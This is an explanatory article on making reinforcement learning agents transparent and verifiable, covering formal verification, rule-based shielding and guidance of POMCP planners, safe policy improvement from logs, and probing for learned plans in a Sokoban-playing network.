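# Making Reinforcement Learning Agents Transparent and Verifiable: Planning, Execution and Testing

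## How learned agents are built, and where they can be inspected, limited and checked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. Engineers now want to use reinforcement learning for driving and energy systems, where a wrong action can hurt people. An agent usually stores what it has learned in a neural network, which people can't read as they would a set of written rules. Researchers working on transparent and verifiable agents look for ways to find out what such a network will do, and to limit the damage when they can't.

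### A robot, a pillar and a charging station

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room to its charging station, and a pillar stands in between. The robot has a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to surrounding objects, and at each step it can go forward, turn left or turn right.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩ in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. S is the set of states, here the robot's possible positions and headings, and A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; on a slippery floor, "forward" sometimes leaves the robot slightly to one side. R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the sensors reveal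 only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to act on observations.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A run under that policy earns a return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, a classic training method, starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects them after every step. In the form given by Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the correction is

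Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for reaching the station and loses 10 for hitting the pillar, which ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A detour around the pillar takes nine steps and returns 0.9⁸ × 10, or about 4.3. A shortcut close to the pillar takes five steps and returns about 6.56 if the robot avoids a collision. If one shortcut in twenty ends in a collision at the third step, the shortcut's expected return is 0.95 × 6.56 − 0.05 × 8.1, or about 5.8, which is still higher than the detour's. A robot perfectly trained to maximize expected return therefore takes the shortcut and hits the pillar on average once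 in twenty trips.

The designer can raise the penalty, but in this example it must exceed 47 points before the agent prefers the detour. That threshold depends on how slippery the floor is and how long both routes are, and the designer may know neither. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the guessed penalty with an explicit limit on expected cost, but this is an average, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "safety as architecture, not as a penalty term" among the directions for the field.

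### Why nobody can read the policy

With few states and actions, Q-learning produces a table, and a user can see why the agent chooses an action by looking up the row, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) point out in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. A table is impractical for the robot's lidar, because twenty beams, each rounded to one of ten distances, already give 10²⁰ rows.

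So developers replace the table with a deep neural network, which passes the readings through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and outputs a score for each action. Every score depends on thousands of weights or more, and generally no single weight represents something like "pillar ahead". It is still possible to prove properties of such a policy, and the main obstacle is scale. Marzari and colleagues compare more than a dozen methods that establish something about a network's decisions, several of them with full mathematical guarantees. Deproost and colleagues call understanding such a policy, or proving properties of it, impossible, which is too strong a claim about proof.

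### Why a good average is weak evidence of safety

A robot that drifts two centimetres to the left changes what it sees next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next. Training may have hardly covered the robot's new view, in which case its next error is likely to be larger. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can behave acceptably at each step and still end in a violation after many steps.

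*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a worst case for how fast such errors can grow in agents that learn by copying an expert. The bound on an early mistake grows by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Over a hundred steps, that would be growth by a factor of roughly 380. In measurements on robot policies, however, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only at the smallest data scale, 100 demonstrations. At that scale, even a policy copied from an expert who reacted only to the present state did best when it executed four actions per observation. Both papers study imitation. A reinforcement learning agent gathers experience in states that its own behaviour brings about, so these results apply to it only in part, and mostly in situations that training missed.

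Rare failures are a separate problem because random testing takes many episodes to find them. If an agent fails with probability p per episode, a tester needs about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. The typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing a fall by random testing would have taken over 300,000 episodes, more than all of training. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so the testers had no basis for choosing among those 36.

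Their remedy was to train a second network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and to start tests in situations where that network predicted failure. In the median case, this found a fall with about 3,100 times fewer episodes, and a crash in a driving simulator with 198 times fewer. The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, so it would miss a wholly new weakness.

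### Where developers can step in

Developers can address these problems at several points in an agent's life. In *Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents*, Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2024) describe their group's work at the University of Verona as raising transparency and safety "from planning to execution and verification". These three stages are a convenient way to organize the field.

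Developers can shape the policy during planning and training by writing rules that steer the agent's search, constraining the training, or choosing a form of policy that people can read. One Verona method starts from an expert-designed baseline policy and falls back on it for state-action pairs that are rare in the recorded data, so the agent improves only where it has evidence. Earlier versions of this idea failed on large problems. The Verona version estimates the improved policy through online search, which let it improve on the baseline in a standard benchmark with 35 machines to administer, where the competing algorithms could not.

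During execution, the policy acts in a world that differs slightly from its model. For a drone, Bianchi and colleagues put a slow planner, which picks target values that avoid no-fly zones, above a fast conventional controller, which uses the equations of flight to turn those values into commands. Other components can intervene while the agent runs. A shield blocks actions that a model of the task marks as too risky, a monitor raises an alarm, and run-time assurance hands control to a trusted controller when the agent is about to break a limit. The group's own monitors learn the normal pattern of a robot's sensor readings and flag departures from it. One tracks the causal relations between sensors, which also hints at where the fault lies. On data from Pepper, a service robot, it scored 95% on a combined measure of missed and false alarms, compared with 90% for deep-learning detectors.

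Verification and testing check a trained policy for violations. Most of this work belongs before deployment, even though verification comes last in the Verona phrase, and any failures found can be fed back into training. The group has also moved part of the checking into the training loop. Full proofs take too much computation to repeat during training, so the group estimates violations from samples.

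### What "transparent" can mean

A policy can be designed to be readable, in a form such as rules, a decision tree, equations or a short program. The robot's policy might be to turn towards the side with more room if the distance ahead is under half a metre, and otherwise to head for the station. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers and counts 54 works of this kind. That total is somewhat high, because the largest group is 20 works on policies that split a task into sub-tasks, and only 12 of those set out to be interpretable.

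The alternative is to train the opaque network as usual and then fit a readable copy to its recorded decisions. Saulières counts 34 such works, half of which use decision trees. Copies tend to grow until they are no longer readable. They are also usually trained to match the network's actions without regard to the consequences of a mismatch, although a steering error of five degrees is harmless in the middle of the room and causes a collision beside the pillar. Deproost and colleagues address this by dividing the state space into cells, each with its own linear formula, and adding cells where the copy does worst according to the original agent's value estimates. If the network stays in charge of the robot, people who rely on the copy will be misled wherever the two disagree. If the copy takes over, people can read the rules the robot actually follows, but the robot usually performs somewhat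 worse.

Researchers can also leave the policy unchanged and inspect the network's internals for traces of concepts or plans. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points to such work on the chess engines AlphaZero and Stockfish, and notes that methods which copy a whole complex policy into a simple model scale poorly. Inspection avoids this copying, but its findings are partial. Finding that the robot's network represents the pillar does not show that the robot will always steer around it.

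The field has no agreed way to classify this work, as Saulières notes. Deproost and colleagues, for instance, have a separate category for algorithms that generate explanations during training.

### Stating what must never happen

Checking an agent requires a precise statement to check it against. A safety property is a statement of something the agent must never do or never let happen. Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use a robot in an office building as their example:

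□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The formula means that the robot visits offices 1 and 2 infinitely often, is never in the conference room while it is busy, and visits the break room at least once. Only the conference room condition is a safety property, because a single bad moment violates it and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. For the robot with the pillar, the safety property is □¬collision. Signal temporal logic, a variant of the language for measured quantities, also gives a margin, so an engineer can tell a near miss from a pass at a safe distance.

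Model checking explores every possible execution of a small discrete model. It either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run in which the property fails.

Assurance about a learned policy varies in strength. A proof covers every case in a stated set. A probabilistic bound limits how often exceptions occur, for example by showing with 99% confidence that at most one input in a thousand leads to an unsafe action. Test evidence covers only the runs that somebody tried. One form of testing is falsification, the deliberate search for a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues credit it with finding bugs at scale, but failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that none exists.

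A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove every property that holds. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use loose bounds on a system's outputs. Suppose such a verifier bounds the robot's score for "forward" between 1.0 and 2.0 and its score for "left" between 1.5 and 2.5. Because the ranges overlap, the verifier cannot rule out that "forward" scores higher for some input, even if "left" is ahead by 0.5 at every input. It has to split the inputs into smaller regions and try again, or stop without an answer.

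Deciding whether a network has any violating input is NP-hard, so in practice the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Listing all the violating inputs is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison of exact and approximate methods from their earlier work, on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one covered about as much in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

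### One decision or the whole journey

The survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, by the strength of their guarantee, and by how much time they cover. When someone claims to have "verified" an agent, the time covered is the easiest of these to overlook.

Step-wise verification checks single decisions. In the survey's navigation example, a policy takes lidar readings and the direction of the goal and outputs three scores: y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. An obstacle is directly ahead. To allow for sensor noise, the verifier considers every input in which each reading is within a fixed amount of its nominal value, and checks whether max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ for all of them. If so, the robot never drives forward from that situation. Any input that violates the inequality is a counterexample. The check needs no model of the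 room, so off-the-shelf tools for neural networks can do it.

It also doesn't cover what happens after the required action. The robot may turn left, as required, and run into a wall two steps later, or it may alternate between left and right turns forever and never reach the station. Closed-loop verification, which the survey calls multi-step, covers the policy together with its environment. For the same navigation task, the verification problem now includes known, deterministic dynamics, a set of starting states and a set of collision states. The property to verify is that no run from any starting state ever enters a collision state.

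Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table work at this level. The verifier has to track a whole set of possible states through the policy and environment. It overestimates this set, and the error grows with each step, until the set may include collisions that could never happen. There are also no standard benchmarks for comparing these methods. The result holds only for the modelled dynamics, so if the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the proof doesn't apply to it. Marzari and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop, or a whole range of environments the robot might encounter.

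## Planning with written rules: a search-based planner under uncertainty

A closed-loop proof requires a model of the environment. An agent with such a model can also use it to plan, by simulating actions before taking one. Some planners of this kind compute each action only when it is needed and never store a policy, so there is nothing to read or verify beforehand, even though they contain no neural network. Since at least 2020, the Verona group has been adding readable rules to one such planner.

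### Acting on a belief

In the tiger problem, a standard test for planning under uncertainty, an agent stands in front of two doors. One hides a treasure and the other a tiger. The agent gains 10 points for opening the treasure's door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it correctly hears which door the tiger is behind 85% of the time.

The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. A partially observable MDP extends an ordinary MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. Here the belief starts at 50% for each door. A growl from the left raises the probability that the treasure is on the right to 85%. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, whereas a growl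 from the right would bring it back to 50%. If p is the probability that the treasure is on the right, opening the right door returns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average, which is −6.5 at 85% and 6.7 at 97%. It is harder to say whether a third growl is worth another point, because that depends on everything the agent might do afterwards.

Finding the best action for every possible belief takes too much computation in all but small problems. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness published in 2010, plans only for the current belief. It stores this belief as a collection of particles, each a guess at the true state, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose an action. Each simulation draws a particle, treats it as the true state, and follows a tree of actions and observations until it reaches a branch it has not tried. It then continues with random actions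 and updates the average return of every branch it passed through. After thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return, makes a real observation, updates its particles and starts again.

Inside the tree, each simulation takes the action a with the highest score. Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, give the score as

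V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where h is the history so far, V(ha) is the average return of the simulations that took a at that point, N(h) counts all simulations that reached it, and N(ha) counts those that took a. The second term favours actions that the search has neglected. The constant c should match the gap between the highest and lowest reward, which is 110 for the tiger.

Suppose the belief is 85% for the right door and ten simulations have run. Eight opened the right door and found seven treasures and one tiger, for an average return of −3.75. One opened the left door and met the tiger, for −100. One listened and then, in its random continuation, opened the wrong door, for a return of −96 with a discount factor of 0.95. With c = 110, the scores are about 55 for the right door, 67 for the left door and 71 for listening, so the next simulation tries listening. With c = 40, they are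 18, −39 and −35, so the search keeps opening the right door. It would return to listening only after about 300 simulations, and many branches deeper in the tree never receive that many.

### Fitting a rule to recorded decisions

Designers set c by hand, and a value that is too low causes occasional bad decisions that are hard to notice. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, look for such decisions with the help of an expert. The expert writes a rule template, which fixes the form of a rule and leaves its thresholds open. For the tiger, with P(right) as the believed probability that the treasure is on the right, the template is:

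- listen when P(right) ≤ x₁ and P(left) ≤ x₂
- open the right door when P(right) ≥ x₃
- open the left door when P(left) ≥ x₄
- where x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₃ > 0.9

A MAX-SMT solver, which works on formulas that mix logic with arithmetic, then fills in the thresholds from a recording of the planner's decisions. It must satisfy every hard constraint, here the last line of the template, and it satisfies as many soft constraints as it can. Each recorded step supplies soft constraints. If the agent opened the right door, its belief then should meet the condition for opening that door, and if it did something else, its belief should not. Suppose the agent listened when its belief was 50% and 85%, opened the right door twice at 97%, and opened it once at 50%. No threshold above 0.9 fits that last step, so the solver leaves that one soft constraint unsatisfied. Any x₃ from just above 0.9 up to 0.97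 fits the other steps equally well, and a second pass moves the threshold as close as possible to the recorded beliefs.

Given a recording made with the faulty c = 40, the solver set the thresholds at about 0.85 for listening and 0.97 for opening. The opening threshold quantifies the expert's assumption that the agent should be reasonably certain before it opens a door.

Some decisions will break any compact rule by a small margin, because the rule is an approximation. To find the serious exceptions, Mazzi and colleagues measure how far the agent's belief was from the nearest of many sampled beliefs that satisfy the rule. They use the Hellinger distance,

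H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The second test, velocity regulation, is closer to a real robot's task. A simulated robot follows a path of eight segments, each of them clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot can't observe the difficulty directly, so it has to consider 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations. Higher speed brings more reward but raises the risk of a collision, which carries a 100-point penalty. With c set slightly too low, the solver produced this rule in 70 seconds: go fast if the segment is clear with probability at least 0.910; or heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.013; or clear with probability at least 0.838 and lightly obstructed with probability at least 0.132. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule, and four of those were more than 0.1 away from satisfying it.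 In the worst case, the robot went fast when it assigned about equal probability to all three difficulties.

The researchers had to judge these four by hand, because nobody can compute the correct policy for a problem of this size. They could compute it for the tiger problem, where at the faultiest setting their method scored 0.98 on a combined measure of missed and false alarms, against 0.44 for isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector. The comparison favours the rule, since isolation forest received no expert knowledge, but it shows how much a few lines from an expert help.

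### Blocking what the rule forbids

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) uses the fitted rules inside the planner. Before each search, a shield compares the current belief with the rule for each action. An action stays available if no rule covers it, if the belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is within a Hellinger distance of 0.1 of a belief that satisfies the rule. POMCP then searches as usual among the remaining actions. If none remain, the agent takes a default safe action, which in the tiger problem is listening.

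They tested the shield on planners with correct values of c and on planners with deliberately wrong ones. They fitted each rule to a recording of the same planner that the rule would shield, including that planner's mistakes.

| Task | c | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (1,000 runs) | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| | 80 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 4 |
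| | 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Velocity (100 runs) | 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| | 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| | 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| | 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

In the tiger problem, the shield fully corrects the planner because the template covers every action and can express the correct policy exactly. The velocity rule covers only the fastest speed, so the planner can still move slowly along a clear path. At c = 70, the shield nearly doubles the return, but it is still about a third of the return with the correct constant. With the correct constant, the shield's gain is small, roughly equivalent to avoiding one or two collisions over 100 runs. The shield added almost nothing to the computing time.

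With a tolerance of 0.1 and an opening threshold of 0.966, the shield lets the agent open a door at a belief of about 0.90, so someone who reads the rule will overestimate how strict the shield is. The shield also checks only the first action of each simulation, because after that POMCP treats its particle as the true state and has no belief to compare with the rule. The search can therefore rate an action highly because of a later move that the shield will forbid when the agent tries to make it.

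A larger worry is that the rule itself may be wrong. The thresholds come from the planner's past behaviour, so a consistently reckless planner will produce a reckless rule unless the expert adds a hard limit such as x₃ > 0.9. If that limit is too strict, the robot would stay slow on clear paths, and search could not override it. The experiments do little to test this risk, since Mazzi and colleagues introduced faults into the planner but used templates they already knew described its behaviour well. Unlike shields computed from a full model of the task, this one comes with no proof about what happens after the permitted action.

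### Learning the rules themselves

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that writing templates is tedious and error-prone in complex tasks. The group next learned whole rules from recordings, first in Mazzi, Meli and colleagues (2023), *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP*, and then in the fuller 2024 study by Meli and colleagues. Their main test is rocksample, in which an agent moves on a grid and knows where the rocks are but not which ones are valuable. It earns 10 points for sampling a valuable rock and loses 10 for sampling a worthless one. It can check one rock per step with a sensor that is less reliable at a distance, and it earns 10 points for leaving the grid on the right.

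The user supplies the concepts from which the learner builds rules. For rocksample, the concepts are the probability that a rock is valuable, its distance, its horizontal and vertical offset from the agent, whether the agent has sampled it, and the percentage of rocks sampled so far. The researchers also added a target, the rock that the agent will sample next. Inductive logic programming then searches for a short set of logical rules that reproduces the examples. Each recorded step gives the learner one action that the rules should derive from the current facts and several others that they should not.

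Meli and colleagues ran unguided POMCP 1,000 times on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks, which took about 12 minutes, and kept the 492 runs with above-average returns. Bianchi and colleagues describe the requirement as fewer than 800 training trajectories. The learner searched about 29,500 candidate rules in six minutes. In ordinary logical notation, one of the rules it found is

target(R) ∧ distance(R) ≤ 0 ∧ ¬sampled(R) ∧ P(R is valuable) ≥ 90% ⇒ sample(R).

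The part before the arrow lists the conditions. The agent should sample rock R if R is its target, it is standing on R, it has not yet sampled R, and it is at least 90% sure that R is valuable. Under other rules, the agent should move towards its target, or check the target if the chance that it is valuable is 50% or less.

Because the rules are readable, a person can also spot the strange ones. One rule has the agent leave once it has sampled a quarter of the rocks and some remaining rock is between five and eight cells away. A rock nine cells away would be a better reason to leave, but it does not meet the rule's condition. The upper limit probably reflects the small training grid.

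The planner uses these rules as advice. When they suggest an action, POMCP starts its search as if ten simulations had already tried that action with a good result, and it may also favour the action in random continuations. Every other action stays available, so with unlimited simulations the planner would still find the best one. A bad rule wastes search time, whereas in a shield it would rule out good actions.

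On the training grid, the guided planner needed 1,024 simulations per step to match what the unguided planner achieved with 32,768. The time per step fell from about one second to a tenth of a second. This reduction was proportionally smaller than the reduction in simulations because evaluating the rules slows each simulation. The rules also carried over to grids of up to 24 × 24 cells. On a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks, the learned rules raised the average return from 9.8 to 14.0. Rules written by experts reached 16.3 but took 34 seconds per step, compared with 16 seconds for the learned rules.

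Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice of concepts. Under the expert rules, the agent stops checking a rock after five measurements. The learner could not learn this rule because none of its concepts recorded past checks. In pocman, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the learned rule made no significant difference to POMCP. The researchers attribute this partly to the game having only four actions. The same rule helped a lot in DESPOT, a planner that depends more on a good default policy. On the larger map, it raised the return from −9 to 65, compared with 71 for the expert rules.

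According to Bianchi and colleagues, the group has since used the same kind of learning to explain reinforcement learning agents in a driving task. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) extends the approach from single actions to macro-actions, sequences of actions that the planner chooses as a unit.

### Planning from a log of past behaviour

In the tiger, velocity and rocksample experiments, the planner predicted outcomes with the same simulator that determined its score. In practice, developers often have no accurate simulator, only an existing controller and a log of what it did. A planner can estimate transition probabilities from the log, but its estimates will be poor for actions that the controller rarely took, and a search for the highest return will tend to choose actions whose returns are overestimated because of these errors.

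The Verona group's method of falling back on a baseline policy guards against this. It builds on SPIBB, a restriction that *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced. If the log contains a state-action pair fewer than a set number of times, the new policy must give that action the same probability in that state as the baseline did. Suppose the baseline reboots machine A with probability 0.2, reboots machine B with probability 0.3 and otherwise does nothing, and the log contains only three reboots of A in this state, which is below the threshold. The new policy keeps the 0.2 for A but may shift the other 0.8 to whichever of the two remaining actions has the higher estimated value. "Safe" here means that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than a stated margin, not that the agent avoids any particular event.

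The original algorithm computes the new policy for every state. The Verona version, MCTS-SPIBB, applies the same restriction inside a tree search and computes the policy only for states the agent reaches. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this policy converges to the original algorithm's as the number of simulations grows. The method applies to fully observed tasks, so it does not need to track a belief over states.

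The tests of MCTS-SPIBB used SysAdmin, a problem in which an agent looks after a ring of computers. Each machine fails with probability 0.05 per step, plus 0.3 for each failed neighbour, and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. With seven machines and a log of only five runs, a standard method that treats all logged data as reliable fell below the baseline, while both SPIBB algorithms stayed at or above it. The original algorithm could handle at most 10 machines, and a faster variant 12. MCTS-SPIBB still improved on the baseline with 35 machines, which have about 34 billion possible states, using 4,000 simulations and about 12 seconds per decision. The improvement was limited because the log of 5,000 runs allowed the algorithm to change only 4% of the actions, and it was measured over 20 runs.

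Bianchi and colleagues claim that competing algorithms fail at that size, but their SysAdmin comparison includes only the two older versions of SPIBB. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, a follow-up by Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, adds a second scalable method that uses dynamic programming instead of tree search. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends the tree search to teams of agents.

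The need for data is harder to remove. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) found in experiments that the guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data. With less, the guaranteed margin is too wide to be reassuring, even when the new policy does well in practice. Tree search doesn't reduce this need for data. Its own proof holds only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, so the guarantee is only approximate for a planner that stops after 4,000.

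## Finding plans inside a trained network: the Sokoban agent

The Verona planners search with an explicit simulator, so an engineer can log the branches they try. Many reinforcement learning agents are model-free, meaning they have no simulator. Training adjusts a network until it produces good actions, and nobody writes a planning procedure into it. Such a network may still plan its moves in advance, in which case an engineer would like to read the plan before the agent acts on it. Researchers have looked for such plans most closely in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

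### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Levels used in research usually have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can therefore make a level unsolvable, even though the player can still move around for a long time afterward.

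*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, a recurrent convolutional network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Each of its layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. At each internal update, or tick, a layer recomputes each square's numbers from those of the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. The most-studied version has three layers and runs them three times before every move.

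After a billion training steps, this version solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. A large conventional image network solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with a built-in module for simulating the future, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues argued that the DRC plans, since it behaves like a planner in handling new levels, learning from little data and performing better when given more time to compute. But this behaviour doesn't rule out the possibility that the network has learned a large collection of reflexes.

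### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC that they had trained themselves and that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that the agent stores its plan as a map, and they defined two concepts for each square:

- Agent Approach Direction: whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, the direction of its next arrival
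- Box Push Direction: whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, the direction of the next push

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label a board only after the episode had ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the network's memory. A probe gives each value k a score,

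lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers at one square in one layer, and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. With five values, the probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve Sokoban by itself. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from another 1,000.

On most boards, the agent never returns to most of the squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one score for each value and averages the five scores with equal weight. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Averaging their published scores for each value gives:

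| Concept | Probe sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction | 1 square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction | 1 square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the raw board shows only what is on it, such as a wall or a box, whereas the network's numbers for that square already reflect the rest of the board. Widening the view from one square to nine is more informative. It roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds less than 0.09 to any of the others, so the network stores most of the relevant information at the square itself.

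Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for the action n steps ahead took an entire layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they beat their baseline by only a modest margin. The plan therefore represents the agent's route more than the timing of its moves. Where two planned paths cross, the plan alone does not show which one the agent will take first.

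### How the plan develops

The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The decoded values contain mistakes, more often about the agent's walking than about its pushes. Over successive ticks, several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much as in a bidirectional search. In some levels, a short route appears first but is blocked, and a longer one replaces it.

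The researchers also changed levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to show a way around it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall, opening a shortcut, the arrows changed to show the shortcut in only three of five. These examples come from handcrafted levels that make the plan easy to see, so they illustrate the process but don't show how often it works.

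Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. They also built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor and seals off another box and target inside. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps at length 10 and three at length 14. One would expect this if a path has to extend backward from its far end before it can affect the first push.

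The gain on ordinary levels is smaller. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with the extra time, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

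The same study found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circling apparently gives the agent time to compute, although an observer would probably take it for a fault.

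### Testing whether the agent uses the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose the network records that a box has a wall on its left. The player can't stand there to push the box right, so a probe could use this record to predict that the next push will be in another direction. The prediction would be better than chance even if the record had no effect on the agent's moves. To find out whether a representation affects what the agent does, researchers have to change it and see how the agent behaves.

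Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights to the network's memory at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Suppose the network's memory holds only two numbers for a square, (0.5, 2.0), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "down". The scores are 0.5 and 2.0, so the probe predicts "down". Adding the weights for "right" once gives (1.5, 2.0), and the probe still predicts "down". Adding them twice gives (2.5, 2.0), and it predicts "right". Adding these weights always raises the probe's score for "right", but the agent's behaviour need not change unless the network uses that direction in its memory to choose moves.

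In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally takes the short one. The researchers added "never" to every square of the short path at each step. They also added the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. Box-Shortcut levels have a short and a long route for pushing one box, and the researchers added the corresponding box directions in these levels. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each test used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, the researchers repeated the tests with random weights of similar size.

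| Levels | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets. They probably disturbed the short route enough to leave the long one as the only option. The same effect may explain part of the trained probes' success, but the gap between the trained probes and the random weights is too large for it to explain all of it.

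Another experiment by Bush and colleagues is more convincing because it improved the agent's choices, which is harder than making them worse. They used 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. They got it to solve levels it otherwise failed by adding a single direction, such as the agent's own step into the corridor. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, adding the agent's step worked well, but adding a direction for the box did no better than random weights.

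Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2024, editing single squares in difficult benchmark levels and counting how often the agent's next action changed to match the edit.

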